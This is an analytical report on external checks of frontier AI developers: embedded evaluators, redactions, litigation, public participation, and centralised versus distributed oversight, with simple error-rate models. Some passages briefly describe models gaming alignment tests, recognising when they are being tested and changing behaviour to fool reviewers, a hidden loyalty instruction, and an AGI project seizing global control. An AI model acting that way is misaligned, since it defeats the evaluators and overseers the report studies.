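Until recently, outside evaluators mostly tested a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face breach, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Testing a finished model also reveals little about whether the company monitors the models it uses in-house.

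Companies also controlled what evaluators could publish. Contracts excerpted in OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) required evaluators to get written approval before publishing their research. The outputs of unreleased models and the terms of the contracts were confidential.

In September 2026 OpenAI's Sam Altman matched Anthropic's promise to give evaluators access like an employee's. The agreements that followed differed a good deal.

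| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people, ongoing | Six people for four months | Staff approved by OpenAI, for six weeks |
| May see | Internal tools and non-public data | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring systems | A handful of models and their raw reasoning; selected tests and transcripts |
| May publish | Its risk assessments | Two reports, including questions it could not assess | One report, covering released models only |
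| Company may redact | Sensitive non-public information | Confidential information, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |

Anthropic's terms are more generous. It gave METR's team equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company cannot veto what METR publishes.

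OpenAI can ask its assessors to delay publication as well as redact material. It signed agreements with Apollo, METR, the nonprofit research lab Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) and will set its own priorities within the agreed access. Goodfire will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He welcomes the programme but concludes that it doesn't meet Altman's pledge. Transluce also says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its staff will not have access comparable to an employee's.

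The limits on talking to staff may matter most. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo can say when OpenAI refuses to confirm something. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). An employee who suspects a cover-up is unlikely to speak on those terms. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

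METR's work at Anthropic shows what better access can reveal. In August 2026 Anthropic told the public that AI had sped up its research, though by less than a factor of two. It was more hesitant in the private report that METR read. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and that the company privately considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated from one of the private indicators that research was going 1.97 times as fast. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Readers of the public report had much less reason to suspect this.

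Those readers still had to take a lot on trust. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying the details could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. These disclosures make redaction embarrassing for a company, but other researchers still can't check METR's reasoning.

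A parliament could not obtain the full report either. Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee responsible for business and science, asked Anthropic for it, and the company declined on 4 December. In his reply the same day, *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (Byrne, 2026), he asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. He accepted that Anthropic might have commercial reasons not to publish the material, but he did not accept that these justified withholding it from legislators.

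Evaluators have had some influence on what companies write and how they test. In May 2026, METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise a public risk report in much the way METR's updated review anticipated. OpenAI changed how it tested its open-weight model gpt-oss for misuse after outside reviewers suggested improvements, and it gave reasons for the suggestions it rejected. But the evaluators did not stop a release in either case.

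Civil society groups also have to work with immature science. Cotra (2026) warns in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is premature to talk of "verifying" safety when researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control. A model can do well on a company's alignment tests because it learned to game them during training. If experts can't yet agree on what the evidence means, more of them need to see it, which makes heavy redaction especially harmful.

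### The Public Citizen lawsuit

Evaluators need a company's permission to do their work, but anyone with a legal claim can sue it. On 12 November 2026 the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. They want the court to block further development of the most advanced models, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (November 2026). Their case relies on California's laws against unfair business practices and cites company leaders' own warnings that the technology could threaten humanity.

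California's main law of this kind, the Unfair Competition Law, prohibits "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business acts. A practice can be unfair even if no other statute forbids it, which helps plaintiffs when legislators have written few rules for frontier AI. Private plaintiffs can't collect damages under the law, but a court can order a business to stop the practice.

The plaintiffs must first show standing, the right to bring the case. Since California's voters tightened the law in 2004, a private plaintiff must have lost money or property because of the practice, so fear of a future catastrophe isn't enough. The state's Supreme Court made this easier for organisations in 2023, when it held that a doctors' association could qualify by diverting resources to counter an insurer's policy. A nonprofit that has moved staff onto AI harms could make a similar argument, as long as their work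 wasn't just preparation for a lawsuit.

The executives' warnings are good evidence that the companies knew about the danger but weaker evidence of how great it is, and the same executives usually add that careful companies can reduce it. If frank warnings helped companies lose lawsuits, executives would have a reason to stop giving them. California judges can also decline to decide a case that would draw them into complex economic policy, as a case about halting an industry would.

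A complete halt therefore looks unlikely. But if the companies' first attempts to have the case dismissed fail, the plaintiffs could demand internal documents and question executives under oath. A judge would decide any request by the companies to keep trade secrets confidential, whereas METR had no judge to appeal to when Anthropic redacted its evidence.

### Do resignations and open letters work?

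In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, asked AI developers in an open letter to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed the letter, but no leading developer announced a pause in response.

In 2026 some of the most prominent warnings about AI came from people who had worked at AI companies. Researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Public attention to AI risk then surged, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81* (September 2026). By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns*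 (October 2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary. On 8 October the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*.

It is hard to tell whether the resignations changed any decision. Both companies promised to embed evaluators in September. Cotra notes that both had also reported slowing some training to improve safety, but connects the slowdowns with a series of incidents in which models misbehaved. NPR reports that Altman's promise came after the Hugging Face attack, growing public worry and Anthropic's announcement of a similar programme. The resignations may have added to the pressure, but OpenAI had several other reasons to act.

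Two earlier cases at OpenAI provide better evidence. In May 2024 journalists revealed that departing employees could lose shares they had already earned unless they promised never to criticise the company. After an outcry among current and former staff, OpenAI released people from those promises. A year later it dropped a plan to free its business from its nonprofit's control, a plan that former employees and charities had campaigned against. OpenAI said it made the decision after hearing from civic leaders and talking to the attorneys general of California and Delaware.

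The attorneys general could have challenged OpenAI's restructuring in court, so OpenAI had to satisfy them, and campaigners could try to persuade them as well as the company. The people who signed the 2023 letter didn't have this option, because no official had clear power to order a pause.

Staff who stay can sometimes put pressure on a company directly, as Google's employees did over Project Maven in 2018. But Reis also describes an anonymous letter in which Google and Amazon workers urged their employers to cancel a contract with Israel. The companies kept the contract, and in 2024 Google dismissed about 50 people after protests against it. An engineer who follows Bengio's advice and leaves can speak more freely and no longer helps to build the next model, but also stops seeing what the company does. If the most worried people all left, evaluators would find fewer employees willing to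 tell them where to look.

### When the public writes the rules

Campaigners often say what the public wants from AI without asking people. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 Americans what rules a chatbot should follow, in an experiment called Collective Constitutional AI. They chose participants to reflect the country's mix of ages, genders, incomes and regions.

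Participants voted on short rules written by others on an online platform called Polis, and could add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The software sorted people into two groups with different voting patterns, and the researchers favoured rules that had broad support in both. They then edited these into a "constitution", a list of principles that Anthropic could use to train a model. About half of its content overlapped with Anthropic's own constitution. The public's version put more weight on objectivity and on accessibility for disabled people.

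Anthropic trained one small model on the public's constitution and another on the company's own. The two did about equally well on language and mathematics, and the public's model showed less social bias on a standard test, but it remained a research model. When Anthropic released Claude 3 in 2024, the company said it had taken one principle from the experiment, on respect for disability rights.

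In 2025, OpenAI similarly surveyed more than 1,000 people in various countries about how its models should behave and compared their answers with its own written rules. It changed some of the rules and declined to change others.

A more recent experiment in Montréal gave participants a larger role. *The urban right to AI* (Mushkani, 2026) describes a two-year project with 30 community organisations on AI-generated images of public spaces. Participants came up with 634 concepts for what makes a space inclusive, from which the project drew six criteria. They then made 37,710 comparisons between pairs of images, which the researchers used to retrain the image generator Stable Diffusion XL.

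At a later workshop, residents made 2,100 judgments comparing the retrained model with the original. They preferred the retrained model in 700, preferred the original in 300, and were neutral in 1,100. Mushkani thinks a city should treat so much neutrality as a reason for more discussion, not as noise for engineers to remove. In a separate study with 28 residents, structured discussion reduced disagreement on some criteria but not on others. An assembly may therefore not produce a single set of public values for a frontier model to follow.

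None of these projects gave participants much power over the finished model. In 1969 the planner Sherry Arnstein arranged forms of citizen participation on a ladder. She classed consultation as tokenism because officials can listen and then do what they had already planned. Citizens have real power only on the higher rungs, where they can negotiate over a decision or make it themselves. Mushkani adapts this idea into a four-tier "right to AI" and insists that participation should give people power.

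On that test, Collective Constitutional AI was a consultation. Anthropic chose the question and the country, then decided which answers to use. The Montréal participants were higher on the ladder because they shaped the criteria as well as the answers, but the researchers still did the training. A developer would share power if, for example, it could not change its model's constitution without an assembly's approval. The assembly would need independent advice and time to study the subject. It would also need members from outside the United States, because the model would have users almost everywhere.

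### Unelected, dependent and easy to shut out

Nobody elected METR or Public Citizen. If the lawsuit succeeded, a few nonprofits would have helped to delay medicines that millions of patients might want, and the patients could not vote them out. The companies' executives also lack a mandate, but that does not give the nonprofits one.

A better reply is that most of these groups don't decide anything. METR publishes findings that others may ignore, and Public Citizen must convince a judge who applies a law passed by elected legislators or voters. The objection gets stronger as a group gains power. If a nonprofit's refusal could block a release, people would be right to ask who appointed its directors and how to appeal its decisions.

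Critics also doubt that these groups are independent of the companies. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with similar ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit, and that METR also has too few staff for the job.

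Money also ties evaluators to the companies they assess. Anthropic has hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator, and Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. According to Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026), Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, but OpenAI covers the computing costs. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators should not hold shares in a company they assess.

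METR's suggestion that Anthropic might have crossed a warning threshold is some evidence that these ties haven't silenced METR. The ties could still have subtler effects, such as making evaluators slower to suspect bad faith in people they know. Having several evaluators with different funders and friends would help more than asking one group to prove its independence.

The hardest objection to answer is that a company can end the access it grants. Ticong (2026) reports in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* that, according to people who spoke to the Financial Times, Anthropic declined in September 2026 to let the UK's AI Security Institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release. The Institute is a government body and had worked with Anthropic before, but it had no legal right to insist.

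Defenders of voluntary access can reply that companies risk bad publicity if they shut evaluators out. Anthropic's refusal made the news, and a company that expelled METR's team would face awkward questions from customers, employees and legislators. But bad publicity is a stronger deterrent when the public is paying attention, as it was in autumn 2026, and a company might accept a few days of it to conceal a finding that could delay its most important product.

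### Rights that a company could not withdraw

Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. The law entitles those supervisors to examine a bank's records, and the bank can't make them leave. AI evaluators would need similar rights to have that kind of authority.

The law could give them a right of access, as the July version of the FRONTIER Act would have done for licensed verifiers. The EU's Digital Services Act already lets regulators require the largest online platforms to give data to approved researchers who study systemic risks. If a similar rule covered frontier developers, a regulator could settle disputes over what evaluators see. A separate rule on redactions could let a legislative committee like Byrne's read sensitive evidence in confidence.

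A right to sue would help groups that have no access. The US Clean Air Act, for example, lets citizens sue polluters for breaking emissions rules. California's SB 53 leaves enforcement to the state attorney general, so a nonprofit that catches a developer violating its published safety rules can complain but can't sue under that law. Legislators could let nonprofits sue without requiring them to show that they had lost money. In federal court, the Constitution would still require a concrete injury, but state courts can be more flexible.

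Employees who report dangers need protection from dismissal and from contracts that forbid them to speak. SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess or manage critical safety risks. It probably doesn't cover an engineer on another team who notices a problem, or an embedded evaluator who works for METR. A broader law could protect both when they report a serious danger to a regulator, whatever contracts they had signed. Such a law would be especially useful at OpenAI, where Apollo can't freely publish what employees tell it.

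People affected by an AI system have even weaker protection, because they usually have neither expertise nor inside information. For AI systems that cities use in public spaces, Mushkani proposes that people have the right to be notified, to receive documentation they can understand, and to challenge decisions. A frontier developer could not hold a hearing for everyone its model affects, but it could be required to answer objections from an assembly that represented them.

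Rights like these would let civil society groups hold up a release that both the company and its government wanted, for example through a nonprofit's court order or an assembly's refusal to approve a constitution. If more groups had such rights, it would be harder for one institution to make a reckless decision alone, but a developer might also wait longer for permission to release a safe model.

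## Should decisions about AI be made in one place or many?

Letting more groups stop a release makes a disaster less likely and a needless delay more likely. Letting more groups release a model on their own does the reverse, because the least careful group can decide the outcome for everyone. Both changes spread power but have opposite effects, so it helps to split centralisation into three questions: how many developers there are, how many actors have a veto, and how many functions one body combines.

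An arrangement can centralise AI development without centralising decisions about it, or the reverse. In the summer of 2026 the United States had several frontier developers, but one government could in practice hold back their models. MacAskill's Intelsat for AGI would have a single project, but any four of its nine founding countries could block a major decision.

### Ten developers and two reviewers

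Suppose ten developers each have a dangerous model and can release it without anyone else's consent. Each has a 5 percent chance of wrongly deciding to do so. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten hold back is 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 60 percent. That leaves about a 40 percent chance that at least one dangerous model is released, compared with 5 percent if there were only one developer with the same judgement.

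Now suppose two reviewers examine each model and either can block it. Each misses 20 percent of dangerous models. If their mistakes are independent, both miss 0.2 × 0.2, or 4 percent, of dangerous models, and those models pass. But each reviewer also wrongly blocks 10 percent of safe models. Both approve a safe model 0.9 × 0.9, or 81 percent, of the time, so they block 19 percent of safe models.

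The voting rule matters as well as the number of reviewers. The table uses the same error rates and still assumes independence.

| Rule | Dangerous models that pass | Safe models blocked |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides | 20% | 10% |
| Two reviewers, either can block | 4% | 19% |
| Three reviewers, any one can block | 0.8% | 27% |
| Five reviewers, any two can block | 0.7% | 8% |
| Five reviewers, three must object to block | 5.8% | 0.9% |

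A five-member board on which any two members can block a model approves fewer unsafe models and blocks fewer safe ones than a single reviewer, but it requires finding five competent reviewers.

Vetoes can also offset the added risk of having many developers. If all ten developers needed approval from both reviewers, a dangerous model would be released only if its developer and both reviewers were wrong about it, which has a probability of 0.05 × 0.04, or 0.2 percent. Across ten such models, the chance of at least one release would be about 2 percent. That is lower than the 5 percent for a single developer without reviewers, but higher than the 0.2 percent for a single developer with both reviewers.

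Combining functions in one body makes the mistakes of developers and reviewers less independent, even though it doesn't change the number of either. Reviewers who work for the head of a project and rely on its internal reports will tend to miss the same problems as its developers.

Shared mistakes change all these figures. If the ten developers always erred together, they would behave like one developer, and the chance of a wrongful release would fall from 40 percent to 5. For reviewers, the effect on safety is the reverse. If both always missed the same dangerous models, 20 percent would pass instead of 4, and the second reviewer would add nothing. (If they also wrongly blocked the same safe models, they would block 10 percent of them instead of 19.)

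Real reviewers probably fall somewhere in between. Suppose that half of each reviewer's misses are dangerous models that any reviewer would miss, and the other half are independent. About 11 percent of dangerous models would then get past two reviewers, and adding more reviewers could not bring the figure below 10 percent.

Different reviewers may well miss the same problems in an AI model. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that frontier systems can often tell when someone is testing them and sometimes change their behaviour. Such a model could fool a company's own staff, a government institute and a nonprofit. A second reviewer is therefore most useful when it uses a different method, such as examining the training data instead of repeating the same tests.

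### The unilateralist's curse

The problem with the ten developers is called the unilateralist's curse. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group whose members can each take an action that affects everyone. They all want what is best for everyone, and each honestly estimates whether the action would do good. The estimates scatter around the truth, and the most optimistic member goes ahead. If each of *N* members has a probability *p* of wrongly thinking a harmful action good, the chance that at least one takes it is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

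The curse can be strong even in a small group. In one of their examples, a single person would misjudge a harmful action about 16 percent of the time. With four people, the chance that at least one goes ahead is about half. Their historical examples include Thomas Austin, a landowner who brought a dozen or two rabbits to Australia in 1859 to hunt. Many other people could have done the same, but only one had to for rabbits to end up destroying large areas of farmland.

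A veto creates the reverse of this problem. When enough parties can block an action, the most pessimistic of them decides whether it happens. In Norse myth, the goddess of the underworld agrees to release the god Baldr if everything in the world weeps for him, but one giantess refuses and he stays dead. Bostrom and colleagues find the same structure in the vetoes of the UN Security Council's permanent members.

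One remedy is for each member to be more cautious the more people could act. In a version of the model where good and bad actions are equally common, a member of a group of four should act only if the benefit looks at least as large as the typical error in the estimates. Another remedy is to agree on who decides. Bostrom and colleagues show that even letting the tallest person decide would remove the unilateralist's curse, because only one estimate would then count, though it wouldn't correct that person's own errors.

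A single AGI project would work much like the tallest-person rule. It would replace ten chances of a wrongful release with one, but the people making the remaining decision would not necessarily be wiser.

A majority vote does better in the model, and it reduces shared bias as long as the members' biases are partly independent. But it is hard to decide who gets a vote. If only those able to act can vote, the electorate excludes people who could have acquired the ability but thought the project too dangerous. A vote among frontier AI developers, for example, would exclude researchers who refused to become frontier developers and the billions of people a release might affect.

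Bostrom and colleagues concede that history may not support deferring to the group. For example, Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, although most colleagues with the same access would probably have voted against the leak. An online reply, *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, emphasises this concession. Bostrom and colleagues argue, however, that people may remember the successes of mavericks better than their failures, and that past societies may have been too hostile to independent action for other reasons.

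A norm of deferring to the group is much easier to defend for AI-related actions that others can't correct than for those they can. A developer who mistakenly publishes a dangerous model's weights can't take them back, whereas an engineer who leaks a mistaken warning about a model causes trouble for a few weeks.

Rendall and colleagues apply the curse to the race for AGI, in which the least cautious developer could determine the outcome. They cite a 2020 survey that counted 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Few of those programmes could have afforded a frontier training run in 2026, so 72 would be far too high for *N*. Frontier developers also read the same research and hire one another's staff, which makes their mistakes less independent and lowers the 40 percent figure.

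Competition, however, can raise *p*. Both OpenAI and Anthropic have made some of their restraint depend on what their rivals do, so one developer's mistake can make the next more willing to take a risk. The formula doesn't account for this influence because it treats each decision as separate.

### What trade and climate treaties suggest

Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) ask in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* whether countries should write the rules for AI developers and reviewers through one global institution or many. They define centralisation as how far a single institution coordinates, oversees or regulates a set of AI issues, not how few companies build AI. They use the history of other international institutions to identify two considerations in favour of centralisation, two against it and two that depend on the institution's design.

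One argument for centralisation is that a central body has more political power. The World Trade Organization became so influential that negotiators of environmental treaties avoided trade measures for fear of conflicting with its rules. Environmental treaties have no comparable central body, and some have worked against each other. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, encouraged industry to switch to hydrofluorocarbons. These are potent greenhouse gases, and governments took decades to agree to phase them down.

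A central body is also cheaper to take part in. A small country or a charity can't afford to send experts to a dozen overlapping meetings, and if only AI companies can, the people who would challenge them will be missing. A dozen organisations would also have to compete for the same scarce machine-learning specialists.

The main drawback of making decisions in one place is slowness. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree on cutting tariffs by 26 percent. Talks that began in 1986 took 91 months to get 125 parties to agree on a 38 percent cut. A central institution can also be hard to reform, as the International Labour Organization was in the 1990s, and it gives lobbyists a single target. However, a scattered system is also vulnerable to lobbying, because powerful companies can send people to every meeting.

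Central bodies also find it hard to combine strict rules with wide membership. Negotiators limited the legal obligations in the 2015 Paris climate agreement so that the US president could join without Senate approval. The UN's inclusive but non-binding Global Dialogue and the EU's binding but regional AI Act already show the same pattern.

Forum shopping, in which governments take an issue to whichever body suits them, can help or hurt. Rich countries moved talks on intellectual property from one UN body to another and then to the WTO, despite protests from poorer countries. But campaigners against landmines got a treaty only after giving up on the UN's usual forum for such weapons and starting a new process. In 2020 some activists wanted to do the same for autonomous weapons, but governments kept their slow talks in the UN forum.

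Coordination does not always need a central authority. Many separate trade agreements gradually came together in the WTO, which nobody had imposed at the start. But this took decades, which is a long time to wait for rules on AI, a technology that changes every few months.

Cihon and colleagues conclude that a well-designed central body covering a coherent set of issues could be worth having, but that locking in a bad one might be worse than fragmentation. *Fragmentation and the Future*, a later version of their work, reaches the same conclusion. The WTO supports their caution more than they acknowledged, because it shows that a central institution with a veto at a critical point can fail all at once. They presented it as the great success of centralisation in February 2020, two months after the US had disabled its appeals body by blocking the appointment of judges.

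### The case for one AGI project

Supporters of a single project want to reduce the number of developers. They usually mean one project for the United States and its allies, since they don't expect China to join at the start. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) examines the idea in terms of racing, security and the concentration of power.

Combining Western developers into one project would give them less reason to race. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* adds that a government project could set one threshold for pausing without the risk that a less careful American company would overtake it. A project that pooled the West's chips might also move further ahead of China, which would give the project time to slow down at the most dangerous stage.

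Forethought counters that regulation could restrain several developers without merging them. Competition sometimes improves safety, because rivals examine one another's systems and publish safety research to look responsible. China might respond by merging its own developers, which would cancel the lead. A government that created the project to beat China would also find it politically difficult to pause just before winning. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is currently racing for superintelligence, and warn that American talk of a race could start one.

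The effect on security is also uncertain. A single project would have fewer systems to defend and more help from intelligence agencies. It would also be a more tempting target, and it could have more buildings and employees to protect if it grew larger than all the separate projects combined. Forethought suspects that merging would do more to stop criminals and weaker states from stealing model weights than to stop China, which has the most resources and would try harder.

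*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* takes no position on whether to merge developers, but describes how to build vetoes into the project if a government merges them. Congress would create a civilian board of technical experts. The project's staff would have to persuade a supermajority of the board that a model was safe at each of several checkpoints: before and after pre-training, before using the model inside the project, and before giving it wider access to data or computers. The project would stop unless the board approved, which reverses the usual burden of proof.

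Any technical employee could also order a brief halt to a training run, much as a worker on a Toyota production line can pull a cord to stop it. Extending the halt would require approval from increasingly senior people, and finally from the board. This is a clever way to limit the disruption vetoes cause. A mistaken halt might delay training by only an hour, so the project can give the power to many people.

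Under the assumptions in the table, such a board could work very well, but it would be hard to make its members independent of the project and of one another. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* suggests recruiting from bodies such as METR and the Commerce Department's testing centre, and acknowledges that the project might already have drafted most of the leading companies' staff. Merging the developers would therefore leave fewer outsiders who knew enough to object.

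The board would also judge only whether a model was technically safe. Political officials would decide what to do with it, so a president could use a model that had passed every checkpoint to spy on opponents. The proposal expressly leaves it to others to address the danger of concentrated power.

### Could the project become a world government?

That danger is the main reason Forethought thinks, very tentatively, that merging Western developers would do more harm than good. With no competitors, the merged project would have little reason to sell its best systems, so everyone else would have weaker AI. Fewer outsiders could detect a hidden instruction that made the AI loyal to one leader. The government and the only AGI developer would also become harder to tell apart.

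Forethought's *AGI and World Government* considers an extreme case of centralisation. Someone must decide what goals to give an AGI, and the obvious candidate is the board that runs the project. If the AGI then helps to build much better AI very quickly, the project might be able to automate almost the whole economy, disarm other countries and prevent anyone else from developing a rival system. Whoever controlled the project would then decide how the rest of the world was governed, including whether to hand power back.

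How likely this is depends on how fast AI improves itself, how long the improvement lasts and how little the project needs from outsiders. If the project still needed foreign factories to make new chips, for example, other countries could demand a say before supplying them. Forethought describes its note as work in progress and presents this outcome as a possibility to take seriously, not a forecast.

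A private company would be less likely than a government project to become a world government, because its own government has an army and could take it over. A government project has no higher authority over it, though other countries could threaten war or withhold chipmaking equipment. These threats would be weaker against a group of allies that controlled the whole chip supply chain.

Putting several allied governments in charge makes it harder for any one leader to seize control, but it also leaves fewer countries outside the project that could check it. Forethought still prefers a coalition of democracies to a single government. It wants the arrangement to be temporary, with each country's share of the votes fixed so that no member could gain power by creating millions of digital citizens.

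The world-government argument supports having several projects less than it seems to, because if AI can improve itself that quickly, one of ten competing developers could pull ahead of the other nine and end up in the same position. Forethought suggests making the leader sell cheap access to its models, or sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power used for its best one. Selling weights would limit the leader's power, but it would also give more developers strong models, and each of them might make the 5 percent mistake.

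A single project is not inevitable either. Training costs favour fewer developers, but if AGI earned more than twice what it cost to build, the market could support two. For example, if each project cost $1 trillion and total revenue was $3 trillion, two projects that split the revenue equally would each make a profit of $500 billion. Competition law would also discourage a merger.

Forethought describes two compromises. In one, a central project would do only the pre-training and safety testing, and private companies would adapt and sell models nearly as capable as its best. In the other, several developers would remain, but each would need a central body's approval to train a much more capable model. On the earlier figures, requiring ten developers to get approval from one reviewer who missed 20 percent of dangerous models would reduce the chance of at least one wrongful release from 40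 percent to about 10 percent.

Keeping several developers under a common veto looks like the better starting point because a government that later found the veto inadequate could still merge them. If it merged them first and regretted it, it would have to break up an organisation that might by then be more powerful than the courts and legislators. Forethought similarly argues that companies compete because they have to, whereas a monopoly's internal checks and balances last only as long as somebody enforces them.

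This judgement depends on how the risk of catastrophe from AI with the wrong goals compares with the risk of dictatorship. Forethought puts the first risk at under 10 percent, which it says is lower than many people's estimates. Someone who put it at 50 percent might reasonably accept a higher risk of dictatorship in return for having fewer developers.

### An Internet for evaluators

Other proposals would spread out the work of checking AI. *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer* (Komaitis, 2026) starts from the call for controls on frontier AI that Finland and Norway launched and that leaders of more than 30 countries had signed by mid-October. Komaitis supports the call's demand for mandatory testing but doubts the need for a new international institution.

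The Internet has no single governor. The Internet Engineering Task Force writes technical standards, regional registries hand out the numbers that identify networks, and the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN) coordinates the system of names. Internet security also developed without a world authority. After the Morris worm, an early piece of malicious software, disrupted much of the Internet in 1988, a coordination centre opened in the United States. Companies, universities and governments also set up their own response teams, and in 1990 an international forum began to connect them.

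Komaitis wants AI evaluation to grow along the same lines. National and regional institutes would use their local knowledge to test models, investigate incidents and challenge companies' claims. A researcher in Nairobi, for instance, might notice a model failing in a public service or a local language when an evaluator in Silicon Valley would not. Common standards would make results comparable, and accreditation would show which institutes could be trusted with sensitive models. Governments would make the rules, companies would provide access, and civil society groups would contribute evidence about people's rights and actual harms.

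The proposal's main strength is that reviewers with different methods and experience should make different mistakes. Common standards could undermine this if every institute ran the same tests. The network would do better to standardise how institutes report results and let them choose some of their own methods.

The weakness of a network of evaluators is that it can't stop a release unless governments give its findings legal force. Internet standards need little enforcement, because a network that ignores them can't communicate with the others. But a developer that ignores an evaluator in Nairobi can still sell its model everywhere else. Komaitis accepts that AI is much more concentrated than the Internet was, and treats the Internet as a lesson in building institutions rather than a blueprint.

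### Four institutions held together by chips

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024; published online 2025) proposes a more powerful package that divides the work among four institutions. One is modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and another on the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT).

| Institution | Members | Job |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic regulators | Each national government | Assess planned training runs, audit data centres and decide on releases |
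| International AI Agency | Participating states | Harmonise safety standards, monitor compliance and share benefits |
| Secure Chips Agreement | Countries that make or use advanced chips | Track the chips and keep them from states that break the rules |
| Allied partnership | The United States, its allies and companies | Carry out frontier training runs |

A company planning a training run above a set amount of computing power would first notify its national regulator. Over time, regulators would also require a risk assessment, and eventually their approval, before training began. They would check the security of the data centre and have independent testers examine the model before release. The international agency would check whether each country's rules met a common standard.

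Access to chips would give countries a reason to comply. Members of the Secure Chips Agreement would not export large numbers of the most advanced chips to any country the agency had not certified. Countries would gain little by stockpiling chips, which go out of date within a few years. Belfield thinks a basic register could start with reports from just six companies, including the chip designer Nvidia and the manufacturer TSMC. Inspectors could check a chip's location by sending it a coded message and timing the reply, which would take slightly longer if the chip had been smuggled from Europe to China.

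The package separates functions well. The people who build AI do not certify a country's rules, and the certifying agency does not make the chips. But it would probably end with very few developers, because the partnership would start with a pilot project and eventually absorb the remaining frontier projects. The four institutions might also be less independent than they look, because the United States would regulate its own companies, lead the partnership and strongly influence chip exports. If the US government misjudged a risk, three of the four could make the same mistake.

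Events since 2024 have shown how much the package depends on American politics. The package built on a US executive order that required companies to notify the government of large training runs, and a new administration revoked the order in January 2025. Rendall and colleagues note that the United States has since loosened its chip controls, for example by allowing exports of Nvidia's H200 to China under certain conditions.

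Belfield also assumes that better AI will keep requiring far more computing power. If developers could train dangerous models on ordinary hardware, the case for all four institutions would be much weaker. He expects the international agency to begin without China, so even a successful package could leave two blocs racing each other.

### Evidence that would favour one side or the other

Measurement could settle some of the disagreement. Researchers could plant known faults in test models and ask several evaluators to look for them separately. Suppose two evaluators each missed 20 percent of the faults. If there were only about 4 percent that neither found, their mistakes would be close to independent, and adding reviewers would be worthwhile. If there were nearly 20 percent that neither found, governments would do better to pay for new methods than for more institutes.

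Evidence about how competition affects safety would help determine how many developers there should be. The case for a single project would be stronger if companies repeatedly weakened their safeguards after a rival released a model and regulators failed to stop them. It would be weaker if competitors often found dangerous faults in one another's models that the developer had missed or hidden.

Security would also be a good reason to merge if foreign spies kept stealing weights from companies that had government help, while comparable government facilities kept theirs safe. Forethought says it might change its mind if this happened, or if China turned out to be unable to speed up in response.

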